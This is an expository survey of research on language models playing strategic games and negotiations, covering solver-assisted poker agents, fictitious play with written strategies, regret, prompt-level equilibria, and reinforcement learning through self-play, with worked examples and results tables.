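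Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, point out that standard tree search can't minimise exploitability in games like poker, while equilibrium solvers that can do so usually don't scale to many players or very large sets of moves. Their system has language models rewrite the search program. The version they studied most closely came first in all four groups of test games, against 15 established kinds of tree search.

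### When the formal game is wrong

A solver can solve a formal game correctly and still produce a bad recommendation if the game leaves out something important. Suppose the owner of the folding bike, whose minimum is $40, makes one final offer to a buyer who values it at $80. In this game, she should ask for just under $80. But if the buyer can get a similar bike elsewhere for $60 and the game doesn't include that option, the buyer walks away, and the owner loses a sale she could have made at just under $60, almost $20 above her minimum.

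Testing the description may not reveal the omission. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a small board game with a tiebreak rule that decides 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones. Code without this rule could pass a check against random games with a perfect score, and it was right about more than 98% of the positions that the search program considered. It still won only 40.4% of its games, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the correct rules. (Aguilar Martín measured this loss with a hand-built program that lacked the same rule, and confirmed the effect with code written by models.)

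The expected damage depends on how many games the check covers:

expected loss = loss from the missing rule × (1 − *r*)^*N*

where *r* is the share of random games in which the rule matters and *N* is the number of games checked. Here the loss is 0.091 and *r* is 0.025. A check of five games would miss the rule 88% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.080. A check of 100 games would miss it 8% of the time, and the expected loss would fall to 0.007.

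Giving the models more examples did not help them repair the code. GPT-5.4 models encoded the rules they had been told but did not infer the missing one, even from examples in which it mattered. A better check includes well-played games. In another of Aguilar Martín's games, a faulty function for guessing hidden information passed all 8,156 checks drawn from 2,000 random games, but the program using it then lost every match. Replacing just one random game with one played by a competent program exposed the fault.

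For a board game, researchers can test the formal game against a referee that applies the true rules before using it. A negotiation has no comparable record of what the other side wants or could do instead, so this test isn't possible.

### Poker agents that call a solver

Poker has exact rules and good solvers, so a language model can query a solver for the right move without first translating the situation into a formal game. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) first examines the mistakes models make without a solver. GPT-4o called a king and a ten a weak hand and favored folding, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, correctly reasoned that it should fold but then raised instead.

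Dai and colleagues then trained the slightly larger Qwen2.5-7B to call a solver during play, in a system called ToolPoker. One request returns the recommended action, the chance of winning and the hands the opponent might hold. They trained the model on about 5,000 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing the solver's action. The table shows the chips won or lost over 100 games, both as an average against four conventional programs and against the one that approximates an equilibrium. Limit Texas Hold'em uses a full deck and fixed bet sizes.

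| | Leduc, average | Leduc, equilibrium program | Limit, average | Limit, equilibrium program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unaided | −73.0 | −68.5 | −121.6 | −101.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained but without a solver | −40.5 | −34.0 | −77.6 | −70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with ToolPoker | +6.8 | −3.0 | +45.0 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, unaided | +14.0 | −24.0 | −46.7 | −205.0 |

The second row shows a model that trained on a solver's choices but had to play without it. The model learned to sound like a professional but kept misjudging its cards, so access to the solver during play accounts for most of the improvement. With ToolPoker, the model mainly passes on the solver's move, and Dai and colleagues attribute its small losses to occasional failed calls. The solver could play for chips without the language model, which adds an explanation of each move. The numbers are rough because a player can win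 or lose up to 99 chips in a single game of Limit Hold'em.

The strongest current models may need less help, since they already play Shadarevian and colleagues' small card games at about equilibrium level. *PokerSkill* (2026) uses a language model without a solver or special training to play two-player no-limit hold'em, a much larger game.

#### Safe play against weak opponents

In Leduc, unaided GPT-4.1-mini won more on average than ToolPoker, although it lost more to the equilibrium program. It won 41.5 and 60.5 chips from two of the weaker programs, compared with ToolPoker's 11.5 and 18.0. The difference could be luck, since there were only 100 games per opponent, but an equilibrium strategy would also be expected to win less against weaker opponents because it does not adapt to their mistakes.

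*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It uses the PSRO loop, but has Gemini 2.5 Pro write each new best response as a program. The programs played 100-hand matches of Leduc, long enough for a program to learn its opponent's habits. The table compares the average results of the strongest version with those of an equilibrium strategy from CFR+, a faster form of CFR.

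| Opponent | Equilibrium strategy | Programs written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 62.1 | 110.3 |
| Folds whenever it can | 57.4 | 42.0 |
| Plays the equilibrium strategy | 0.0 | −4.4 |

The best of these programs estimates how often the opponent folds and uses that estimate to calculate the value of each raise. Against an opponent who never folds, it stops bluffing and raises only with strong cards. The equilibrium strategy keeps bluffing because bluffs help protect it from better players. Averaged over the three opponents, the adaptive programs earned 49.3 and the equilibrium strategy 39.8, although the adaptive programs lost slightly to the equilibrium player and won less than the equilibrium strategy did from the opponent that folds.

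### Several equilibria and several players

In two-player zero-sum games, it does not matter which equilibrium a solver finds, because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. If the two players follow different equilibria, their strategies still form an equilibrium. This stops being true when both sides can gain. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, two agents whose solvers return different equilibria may both get nothing.

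Bargaining has the same problem on a larger scale. If the owner would take $40 and the buyer would pay $80, and both must name a price at the same time and agree on it, every price in between is an equilibrium. To select one, the mathematician John Nash proposed the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. For a price *p*, that product is (*p* − 40) × (80 − *p*), which is largest at $60. Gemp and colleagues also ran PSRO with this rule in place of their usual equilibrium. The rule gives a definite answer, but it helps only if the other side accepts the same rule.

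Finding an equilibrium can also take too long. *LLM Active Alignment* (2026) notes that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so researchers expect no efficient general method for it. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, which is one reason solvers have done so well in two-player poker.

With three or more players, even a correct equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player protection from losses. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, that player pays each of them 1 chip. If everyone chooses heads or tails with equal probability, the game is in equilibrium and each player breaks even on average. But if two friends secretly agree to always match each other, the third player differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 chip per round, despite still playing the equilibrium strategy.

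Diplomacy is mainly about forming such alliances, so Cicero's plans depended on what its human allies and rivals would do. Its planner therefore kept its predictions close to how people had played in past games, rather than looking for an equilibrium among perfectly rational players.

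## Improving a strategy by repeated simulated play

An equilibrium solver needs a formal game with a finite list of moves, which a negotiation does not have. Fictitious play, an older procedure, only requires each player to find a good reply to how the others have played so far, and a language model can attempt that in plain words. Researchers have therefore had models rehearse a game against themselves and keep the resulting strategy. Unlike self-play used for training, this rehearsal doesn't change the model's weights.

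### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. In every round, each player looks at how often the opponent has made each choice and plays the best response to those frequencies.

Suppose that in matching pennies, where Row wants a match, both players show heads in the first round. A player who has seen equal numbers of heads and tails shows the opposite of their own last choice.

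| Round | Row shows | Column shows | Row's heads so far | Column's heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | heads | tails | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | tails | tails | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | tails | tails | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | tails | heads | 40% | 40% |
| 6 | tails | heads | 33% | 50% |
| 7 | heads | heads | 43% | 57% |
| 8 | heads | heads | 50% | 63% |

In round 4, for example, Row has seen one head and two tails from Column, so Row shows tails. The averages swing above and below one half, and the swings get smaller over time. The moves never become random, and anyone who knew Row's rule could win every round. The useful result is the average, played as a mixed strategy. After eight rounds, a player using Column's average would still lose 5/8 − 3/8 = 0.25 per round to an opponent who had noticed it.

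Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's version updated the players' beliefs in a different order from the modern one, which can affect the results. In matching pennies, if Column counts Row's new coin before replying, and each player shows heads when the other's past heads and tails are equal in number, then both players will have shown heads exactly half the time after every second round.

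Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, whichever order the players use, but they can do so very slowly. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that four times as many rounds would always halve the distance from equilibrium, measured as the total the two players could gain by best responding to each other's averages. A 2025 counterexample refuted this. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then used ChatGPT and Gemini to help construct games in which convergence is arbitrarily slow. In one with 76 actions per player, halving the distance takes about 256 times as many rounds.

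Outside zero-sum games, the averages may never settle. In a 1964 example by Lloyd Shapley, each player has three choices, arranged in a circle. One player wants to match the other, who wants to be one place further round. Play cycles through six combinations of choices, each lasting about 1.5 times as long as the one before, so the averages circle the equilibrium forever.

Agents can play badly even when their averages do settle. In the game Mu and colleagues used, two agents earn points only if one chooses A and the other B. If both start with A and follow the tie rule above, both switch to B, then back to A, and so on. Each agent's average approaches half A and half B, which is an equilibrium, but neither earns any points. Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, show that players do better in such games if they gradually forget the past and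 occasionally act at random.

### Written strategies in place of moves

Multi-Agent Fictitious Play, published in June 2026, applies the procedure to strategies written in ordinary language. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, assign one agent to each party, all running on the same model:

1. Each agent writes a first strategy based on the rules and its party's role, goal, private information and payoffs.
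2. For each party, the model summarises all the strategies written so far into a single one. This takes the place of the average.
3. Each agent writes a new strategy that should do as well as possible against the other parties' summaries.
4. After four rounds, the model summarises each party's strategies one last time, and these summaries are the result.

For the folding bike, the seller's first strategy might be to ask for $75 and hold out for $65. The buyer's reply might be to bid $45 and mention another bike for sale nearby. The seller's next strategy has to account for that possible bluff, and the buyer's next strategy has to account for a seller who may see through it. Each time, the model replies to a strategy it can read. Because that strategy was itself a reply to an earlier one, the anticipation builds up over the rounds, and the model never has to work out what the buyer thinks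 the seller thinks the buyer will do.

This also keeps the number of model calls down. With *n* parties and *K* rounds after the first drafts, the method needs 2*n*(*K* + 1) calls. For five parties, four rounds take 50 calls, and each further round adds ten. Those 50 calls produce a strategy for every party, whereas K-Level Reasoning needs 85 for one player's decision at depth 4.

Replying to the average of all earlier strategies is more cautious than replying to the latest one. In the guessing game with a large group and a fraction of 0.8, replying to the latest guess produces guesses of 50, 40, 32 and 25.6. Replying to the average of all earlier guesses produces 50, 40, 36 and 33.6. These are close to the cognitive hierarchy model's predictions for a mixed group.

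### Results in 13 games

Shen and colleagues tested the method in ten strategic games, from tic-tac-toe to liar's dice, and in three negotiations. The strategies for each method were written before play began, and the open model Qwen3.5-35B then followed them during play. Every pair of methods played 16 matches per game, and the researchers repeated the experiment eight times. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

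In the robustness test, a language model attacked a fixed strategy. The attacker had ten rounds to rewrite its own strategy, with four matches in each round to learn from. The score is the fixed strategy's result in its worst round. The worst of ten small samples tends to be low even if the attacker learns nothing, so the scores probably make every method's strategies look easier to exploit than they are.

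Qwen3.5-35B wrote all the strategies in this table.

| | Average payoff | Worst case against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 0.500 | 0.355 |
| Self-reflection | 0.477 | 0.348 |
| Debate | 0.496 | 0.363 |
| Theory-of-mind prompt | 0.527 | 0.369 |
| Fictitious play, latest strategy only | 0.491 | 0.374 |
| Multi-Agent Fictitious Play | 0.533 | 0.421 |

The method mainly improves robustness. It beats the theory-of-mind prompt by 0.052 in the worst case, a little over twice the standard error of the difference, but by only 0.006 in average payoff, which is well within the noise. It raises payoff over a single answer by 0.033, which is a larger gain but still small.

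Average payoff may also be an insensitive measure of a written strategy's quality. Qwen3-1.7B, which is about a twentieth the size of the larger model, wrote strategies that scored 0.496 and 0.359 when the larger model played them. The larger model's own single answers scored almost the same.

Neither self-reflection nor debate reliably helped. In self-reflection, the model criticises and rewrites its own strategy; in debate, two copies of the model revise their proposals after reading each other's. The strategies improved slightly in the first round or two, then stalled or got worse. Neither procedure makes the model look for a strategy that counters an opponent's.

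Shen and colleagues attribute the theory-of-mind prompt's weaker robustness to reasoning in a single chain. But they describe the prompt as a four-level version of K-Level Reasoning, with a separate call at each level that writes both sides' strategies in response to the previous level's, so the reasoning is already split into shallow steps. The prompt differs from Multi-Agent Fictitious Play mainly in that each level's strategies respond only to the latest ones, and in that it uses four calls rather than at least 16 for two players. The comparison is therefore evidence for averaging, for extra computation, or for both.

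#### Where it did worse

Multi-Agent Fictitious Play scored lower than a single answer in Nim (0.485 against 0.601) and Connect Four (0.537 against 0.559). These are games of perfect information, in which both players see everything and take turns, so every position has a best move and players have little reason to hedge against different opponents. Shen and colleagues argue that ordinary step-by-step reasoning is enough to look for such moves. Their method scored higher than a single answer in Kuhn poker, which has hidden cards (0.583 against 0.493), and in the dice game Pig (0.557 against 0.493). In the price negotiation, the game most like the bike sale, it scored 0.472, above a single answer (0.413) but well below the theory-of-mind prompt (0.573).

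The largest exception was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the version that replied only to the latest strategy scored 0.899 and the full method scored 0.500. Their worst-case scores were 0.469 and 0.125, respectively. The latest-strategy version quickly settled on always defecting, while the full method's summaries also include its earlier strategies. If the first strategy cooperates and the next three defect, a true average of the four still cooperates a quarter of the time, which an attacker can exploit.

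The scoring made constant defection look better than it is. Whoever had more points at the end won the match, and a player who always defects can never finish behind. Two players who cooperated throughout would each earn more points than two constant defectors, but both matches would count as draws.

This one game strongly affects the overall averages. In the other twelve, the average payoff is 0.457 for the latest-only version, 0.535 for the full method and 0.539 for the theory-of-mind prompt, so the full method loses its small lead over the prompt. It still leads in the worst case, at about 0.45 against 0.40.

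### Is a text summary an average?

In fictitious play, the average of an opponent's past strategies is a set of probabilities, but a text summary of those strategies can describe an opponent who doesn't exist. Suppose half of the buyer's past strategies accept any price up to $55 and the other half accept any price up to $75. A summary might describe a buyer who pays up to about $65. The best reply to that buyer is to ask for $65, which would earn $25 over the owner's $40 minimum. The table shows what each price earns on average against the real mixture.

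| Price | Chance of a sale | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $55 | 100% | $15 |
| $65 | 50% | $12.50 |
| $75 | 50% | $17.50 |

The best reply to the summary is the worst of the three prices. Shen and colleagues prompted the model to represent an even mixture of the past strategies and not to pick out one of them, but they did not measure how well it did this. Their robustness results show that the summaries are useful, but summaries could be useful without averaging the strategies.

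A second difficulty is that the model may be unable to follow the final summary when it plays, even if the summary gives the correct bluffing rate, such as a third of the time. *Do Language Models Mix?* found that no tested model could reliably follow set probabilities without a randomisation tool. With an external number generator, the models followed them closely but still did not reliably choose equilibrium probabilities themselves.

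#### Imitating the opponent instead

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in repeated negotiations with a real opponent. Negotiators hardly ever send the same message twice, so counting past messages is useless. Instead, the agent gives a language model the record of earlier talks and has it play the opponent. If the model imitates well, it should sometimes act like the $55 buyer and sometimes like the $75 buyer, as a real average would.

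Before each message, the agent comes up with five approaches and drafts a message for each. It then simulates the rest of the negotiation after each draft and sends the draft that earned the most in simulation. The model imitating the opponent is prompted to assume the reaction best for the agent whenever it is unsure how the opponent would react, which encourages the agent to try new approaches.

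In the price negotiation, the seller's cost was 43 and the buyer's budget was 63. Two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents negotiated 20 times with only the record of their past talks to learn from, and their results in the last five talks were mostly no better than in the first five. Simulation raised Claude Sonnet 4's result by 3.0 points as buyer and 2.8 as seller, on the paper's scale, but these gains are small compared with their margins of error. Llama 3.3 gained 4.8 points as buyer and 14.7 as seller, and Qwen3 gained 10.0 and 18.5.

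Liu and colleagues also had the model carry out the whole procedure in one long answer, imagining both sides of every conversation. Separate simulations did better in 11 of 12 comparisons across the three models and two games. This result supports splitting up the reasoning more directly than the 13-game test does, although separate simulations also use more computation.

Simulating to the end of one negotiation is still short-sighted if the two sides will meet again. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) shows that agents who predict only their opponent's next move and respond to it eventually come close to an equilibrium of the single-round game, such as mutual defection. To reach equilibria that depend on later rewards and punishments, agents need to guess the opponent's whole strategy and plan over future rounds. Simulations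 with Qwen3.5-27B were consistent with this. The proof assumes that agents give some probability to their opponents' true strategies and excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors.

### Regret

Regret measures how well a player has learned over many rounds. It is what the player would have earned by repeating the best single choice in every round, minus what the player actually earned. In the eight rounds of matching pennies above, Column won three and lost five, for a total of −2. Row showed four heads and four tails, so Column would have broken even by showing either side every time. Column's regret is therefore 2, or 0.25 per round. Row's regret is 0, because Row earned 2 points and its best single choice, always showing heads, would have earned the same.

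If both players' regret per round shrinks to zero in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Plain fictitious play doesn't guarantee this against every opponent, because an opponent who can predict its choices wins every round. Smooth fictitious play adds random noise to each choice. With the right amount of noise, total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does. The limit on regret per round is therefore a tenth as high after 100 times as many rounds.

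In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the regret of GPT-4 and other models without adding any method to improve their play. They gave the models the loss each choice would have brought in every past round, and the models then gave the probability of making each choice in the next round. In most tests, including random games with three and four players, the models' regret per round shrank as play continued. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard learning algorithms.

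Park and colleagues found no reliable sign that GPT-4's regret per round was shrinking when it played an opponent that reacted to its probabilities. In each round, whichever of two options GPT-4 was more likely to choose lost 10 points, and the other lost nothing. A player who puts 60% on one option loses 6 points per round on average. Since the two options lose 10 points between them, always choosing the better one would lose at most 5 per round on average, so the player's regret is at least 1 per round. A player can avoid this only by staying close to 50% on each option.

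Another experiment gave GPT-4 either the full record or a summary listing only each option's total loss. The better option alternated for a while and then stayed the same. GPT-4 had lower regret than the standard algorithms with the full record, but its regret was much higher with only the totals.

Those totals were exact, so vague wording did not cause the problem. An average leaves out the order of events. For example, if Row used fictitious play against the program that took turns in the Battle of the Sexes, Row would estimate that the program picks football half the time. Row would then expect 5 points from football and 3.5 from ballet, and would soon choose football in every round, which is the same mistake GPT-4 made without help.

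Low regret can also be misleading in a repeated game, because regret is calculated as if the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the player did. A player who always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma has zero regret, even if the other player would have cooperated in return for cooperation.

### Equilibria between prompts

When a person has a language model play a game for them, the person chooses the prompt and the model chooses the moves. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) treats the prompts as the strategies. A pair of prompts is in equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by switching to another available prompt. If each player has a finite list of prompts and may choose among them at random, at least one equilibrium exists.

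Such an equilibrium can differ a lot from the ordinary one. Suppose that in matching pennies, Row has one prompt that makes the model show heads 70% of the time and another that makes it show heads 40% of the time. Column's two prompts give 60% and 55%. Row does best with its first prompt and Column's best reply is its second, so neither gains by switching, and Row wins 0.04 per round on average. If Column could choose heads or tails directly, it would always show tails against Row's first prompt and win 0.4 per round on average. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) gives a similar example for rock-paper-scissors, but assumes which prompts do best instead of measuring them.

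The robustness scores of Multi-Agent Fictitious Play have the same limitation. The attacker could only use strategies that one language model could write and another could carry out, so a human expert or a conventional program might do more damage.

Picking prompts at random could also solve the problem of averaging. If Column has one prompt that gives 60% heads and another that gives 45%, it can use the first a third of the time and show heads exactly half the time. A program could similarly keep all the written strategies from fictitious play and draw one with a random number generator before each game. This would produce a true average without depending on the model's ability to randomise. Shen and colleagues did not include this version in their comparison.

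## Training models by play

A strategy that a model writes down during simulated play helps only while it is in the prompt. Reinforcement learning through play changes the model's weights instead. The model has to play new games after every few updates, which takes a lot of computation, so most published experiments use small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

### From a score to new weights

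A score of $15 means little until it is compared with what else was possible. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the others. The advantage of an attempt is

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model sells the folding bike four times. Its reward for each sale is the amount it earns above the owner's $40 minimum. The four rewards average 10, with a standard deviation of about 10.6.

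| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells at $65 | 25 | +15 | +1.41 |
| Sells at $55 | 15 | +5 | +0.47 |
| No deal | 0 | −10 | −0.94 |
| No deal | 0 | −10 | −0.94 |

The training makes everything the model wrote in the two successful negotiations slightly more likely, and everything it wrote in the failed ones slightly less likely. A cap on each update stops a few lucky games from changing the model too much. If all four attempts earn the same, the model learns nothing from them.

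In self-play, a copy of the model plays the buyer and learns from the same conversations. Asking for $65 may work while the buyer still gives in easily but fail once the buyer has learned to hold out, so the seller has to keep relearning which offers are good.

The reward also arrives only at the end. If the seller opens well but ruins the deal with its last message, the opening gets the same −0.94 reward as the last message.

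Training can also misjudge results when the players' roles are unequal. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4 and the second averages −0.4. The average over both roles is 0, so a draw earns either player an advantage of 0, although it is a good result for the second player and a poor one for the first. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one model play both sides of three games and compared each result with a running average for that role in that game. In the example above, a draw would then count as +0.4 for the second player and −0.4 for the first. Without the separate averages, the model gradually stopped reasoning before its moves, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the score rose from 40% to 47%.

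*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also separated the roles, and credited each turn only with the points earned from that turn onwards. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The team earns a point for each card it plays correctly, so an earlier mistake no longer reduces the credit for a good hint. Tic-tac-toe gives no points before the end, so good and bad moves are still all credited with the final result.

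### Rewarding an accurate picture of the opponent

He, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Strat-Reasoner*, which appeared at the ICML conference, added feedback on the reasoning behind each turn. Before every move, the model thinks freely and then fills in four fields about itself and its opponent. These make the idea behind the cognitive hierarchy, that players reason about each other's reasoning, into something a program can grade. For the folding bike, the seller's notes might look like this:

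| Field | What the seller might write | What the training compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's intent | The buyer wants money off for the latch | The intent the buyer wrote down last turn |
| Opponent's prediction | The buyer expects me to ask for $65 | The prediction the buyer wrote down last turn |
| Own intent | Get at least $60 | Nothing, but the buyer is graded on guessing it |
| Own prediction | The buyer will accept $65 | What the buyer does next |

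The base model scores each of the three comparisons from 0 to 1. If the seller gets 0.9 for the buyer's intent, 0.6 for the buyer's prediction and 0 for the third because the buyer walks away, its score for the turn is 0.5. The opponent's notes are available only during training, so in later games the model has to rely on its own guesses.

At each turn, the model writes two versions of its notes and move, and the GRPO formula compares their scores. With only two scores, the formula always gives +1 to the better version and −1 to the other, whether the scores are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.50. A small error by the judge can therefore count as much as a large difference in quality. He et al. checked the judge by giving six models the same comparison, between the prediction "Prevent opponent's diagonal" and the opponent's own note that it was blocking a diagonal. Their scores ranged from 0.85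 to 1.00. This shows that the models agree on an easy match, but the test did not measure whether they could reliably rank two similar answers.

The training adds 0.2 times this advantage to the advantage from the game itself. In Mini Hanabi, a small version of the game with a maximum score of 4, the final score was 2.37 with a weight of 0.2 and 2.15 with a weight of 0.1. With a weight of 0.3, the score reached 2.32 during training but ended at 1.81. Too much reward for inferring what the partner is thinking apparently distracts the model from playing the right cards.

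#### Results

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi. They then tested it on those games and on a harder game related to each, which it had not trained on. In the competitive games, it played against search programs or equilibrium strategies. The table shows the average of its scores when moving first and second, and higher is better. For tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, the scores are against the stronger of the two search programs.

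| | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Mini Hanabi | Connect Four (unseen) | Leduc Hold'em (unseen) | Simple Hanabi (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 67.9 | 70.4 | 58.5 | 60.6 | 58.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 73.6 | 75.5 | 72.9 | 58.1 | 67.6 | 65.4 |
| SPIRAL, 4B | 71.0 | 63.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 56.0 | 55.6 |
| MARSHAL, 4B | 78.7 | 74.5 | 77.1 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 65.7 |
| Strat-Reasoner, 4B | 75.4 | 92.3 | 80.2 | 72.6 | 68.4 | 68.6 |
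| GPT-5-mini | 84.6 | 82.1 | 86.0 | 84.5 | 87.8 | 72.8 |

The headline figure, an average improvement of 22.1%, matches the average relative gain over untrained Qwen3-4B across all scores in the paper, including those against the weaker search programs. The gain is about 25% in the games used for training and 19% in the unseen ones.

Strat-Reasoner beats MARSHAL by a large margin in Kuhn poker but by a small one in most other games, and MARSHAL did better in tic-tac-toe against the stronger search program. Strat-Reasoner also trains a separate model for each role in each game, which is easier than training one model for all of them and gives it a further advantage over a general model such as GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was still clearly ahead in all three unseen games.

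He and colleagues tested the parts of the method only in Mini Hanabi. When the model filled in the four fields without the reward for agreement, it performed at about its baseline level, so the prompt alone does not explain the gain. Using the judge's raw scores without comparing the two versions made training unstable. They did not test whether the model needs to guess the opponent's thoughts, or whether a reward for predicting the opponent's next move would be enough.

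### Anticipating how the opponent will learn

Suppose the seller learns to accept any first offer above $40. This avoids failed talks for now, but a buyer who is also learning will soon start to open at $41. Ordinary training notices the cost only after the buyer has changed. Foresight Policy Optimization (FoPO), which Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, developed, tries to take it into account earlier. Each update has the form

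change in weights = α × (direction that improves own result − β × drift from the old model + η × foresight)

Here α sets the size of the update, and β and η set the weights of the other two terms. The foresight term multiplies an estimate of how a change in the model's play would alter the opponent's next update by an estimate of how much the model's result depends on the opponent's play. An exact calculation would take too much computation for a large network, so FoPO uses an approximation.

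Wang and colleagues trained models in two conversation games. In the cooperative one, a speaker names features of an object, such as "circle", until the listener identifies the object, and fewer turns earn more points. In the competitive one, an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word without realising it. The researchers then tested the models in seven unseen games, including an auction and a guessing game. FoPO adds foresight to the standard algorithm PPO, so PPO is the most direct comparison.

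| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| Trained to imitate example games | 57.2 | 61.0 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 56.7 | 62.1 |
| Imitation, then FoPO | 60.1 | 64.3 |

The untrained scores are averages of the seven game results in the paper. The paper gives untrained scores of 51.9 for Llama and 51.5 for Qwen, but using its Qwen figure would make the total gain look about twice as large as it was. Foresight itself added 3.4 points for Llama and 2.2 for Qwen. More than half of Qwen's 2.2 points came from one game, in which players decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded.

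GRPO failed in the cooperative conversation game, possibly because it scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. For example, the listener might find the right object in all four attempts, with two taking slightly longer and earning 0.9 instead of 1. The formula gives the quicker attempts +1 and the slower ones −1, so the model learns to avoid the slower conversations even though they succeeded. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened but did not test it directly.

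#### Training an adviser

One model can learn the strategy while another writes the messages. In *EPO*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama 3 8B model to suggest a strategy before each message, which GPT-4o then wrote and for which it could ignore the advice. GPT-4o's weights never changed, so the training could not damage its other abilities. After each conversation, another copy of GPT-4o picked out the suggestions that had mattered most, and the training rewarded those.

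The table shows how well the speakers achieved their goals, scored from 0 to 10, in the hard scenarios of SOTOPIA, the collection of role-played social situations. Both speakers had the adviser.

| Adviser | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 6.50 |
| GPT-4o | 6.73 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on examples | 6.76 |
| Llama 3 8B, rewarded for the final score only | 6.95 |
| Llama 3 8B, rewarded for individual suggestions | 7.20 |
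| The same with repeated self-play | 7.78 |

Each addition helped, and the small trained adviser was more useful than GPT-4o advising itself. But GPT-4o also graded the conversations, so the adviser may partly have learned which strategies GPT-4o rates highly, and a human judge might see a smaller difference. SOTOPIA's overall score, which covers more than the speakers' goals, rose only from 3.42 to 3.58.

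### Transfer to other kinds of reasoning

Some of these researchers claim that training on games also makes models better at unrelated problems. In SPIRAL, playing only tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to 39.7%. SPIRAL also found that habits from the games, such as working through cases one by one, appeared in the model's solutions to mathematical problems.

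A base model has learned to continue text but has had little or no training in answering questions, so part of this gain may come from learning to work through a task and give an answer. The gain was much smaller in models that could already do this. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved from 60.4% to 61.8%.

The game results support the same conclusion. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3-4B-Base won 18.7% of games on average before SPIRAL's training and 59.5% after it. The ordinary instruction-following version of the same model won 57.6% without training on these games. That version won 46.2% of negotiation games, more than the SPIRAL model trained on all three games (33.2%) or the one trained only on negotiation (39.1%).

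Learning to make valid moves can account for a large part of such gains. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 121 of its 160 board games before GRPO training because its move was illegal or unreadable. After training, it played 154 games without a single forfeit, 77% of its moves in completed games were optimal, and its rating rose from 1287 to 1525. The model clearly learned something about the game, but the rating does not separate better play from learning the rules and the answer format.

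MARSHAL started from a model that could already reason, so its results are better evidence of transfer. Yuan and colleagues put the trained model into two existing systems in which several copies of a model work on a problem together, by debating in one and cooperating in the other. Average scores on seven tests rose from 72.5% to 76.0% in the debate system and from 79.1% to 82.2% in the cooperative one. The model trained only on tic-tac-toe improved more in the debate system, and the model trained only on Mini Hanabi improved more in the cooperative one, which suggests that the kind of game matters. The most striking result, a gain of 10 percentage points on a mathematics competition, corresponds to only three more correct answers out of 30.

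### Which opponents to train against

Self-play automatically provides an opponent of about the right strength. A fixed opponent may be too strong for the model to learn from at first, and the model may later learn tricks that work only against that opponent.

SPIRAL compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent. Self-play led to larger gains on the reasoning tests, which is stronger evidence in its favor than the win rates. Training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite raised the model's win rate against that opponent from 0% to 62.5%, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model was exploiting a fixed opponent. But a model that was really improving would also win more often. In self-play, the model won about half its games against a slightly older version of itself throughout training, as would a model that had stopped learning.

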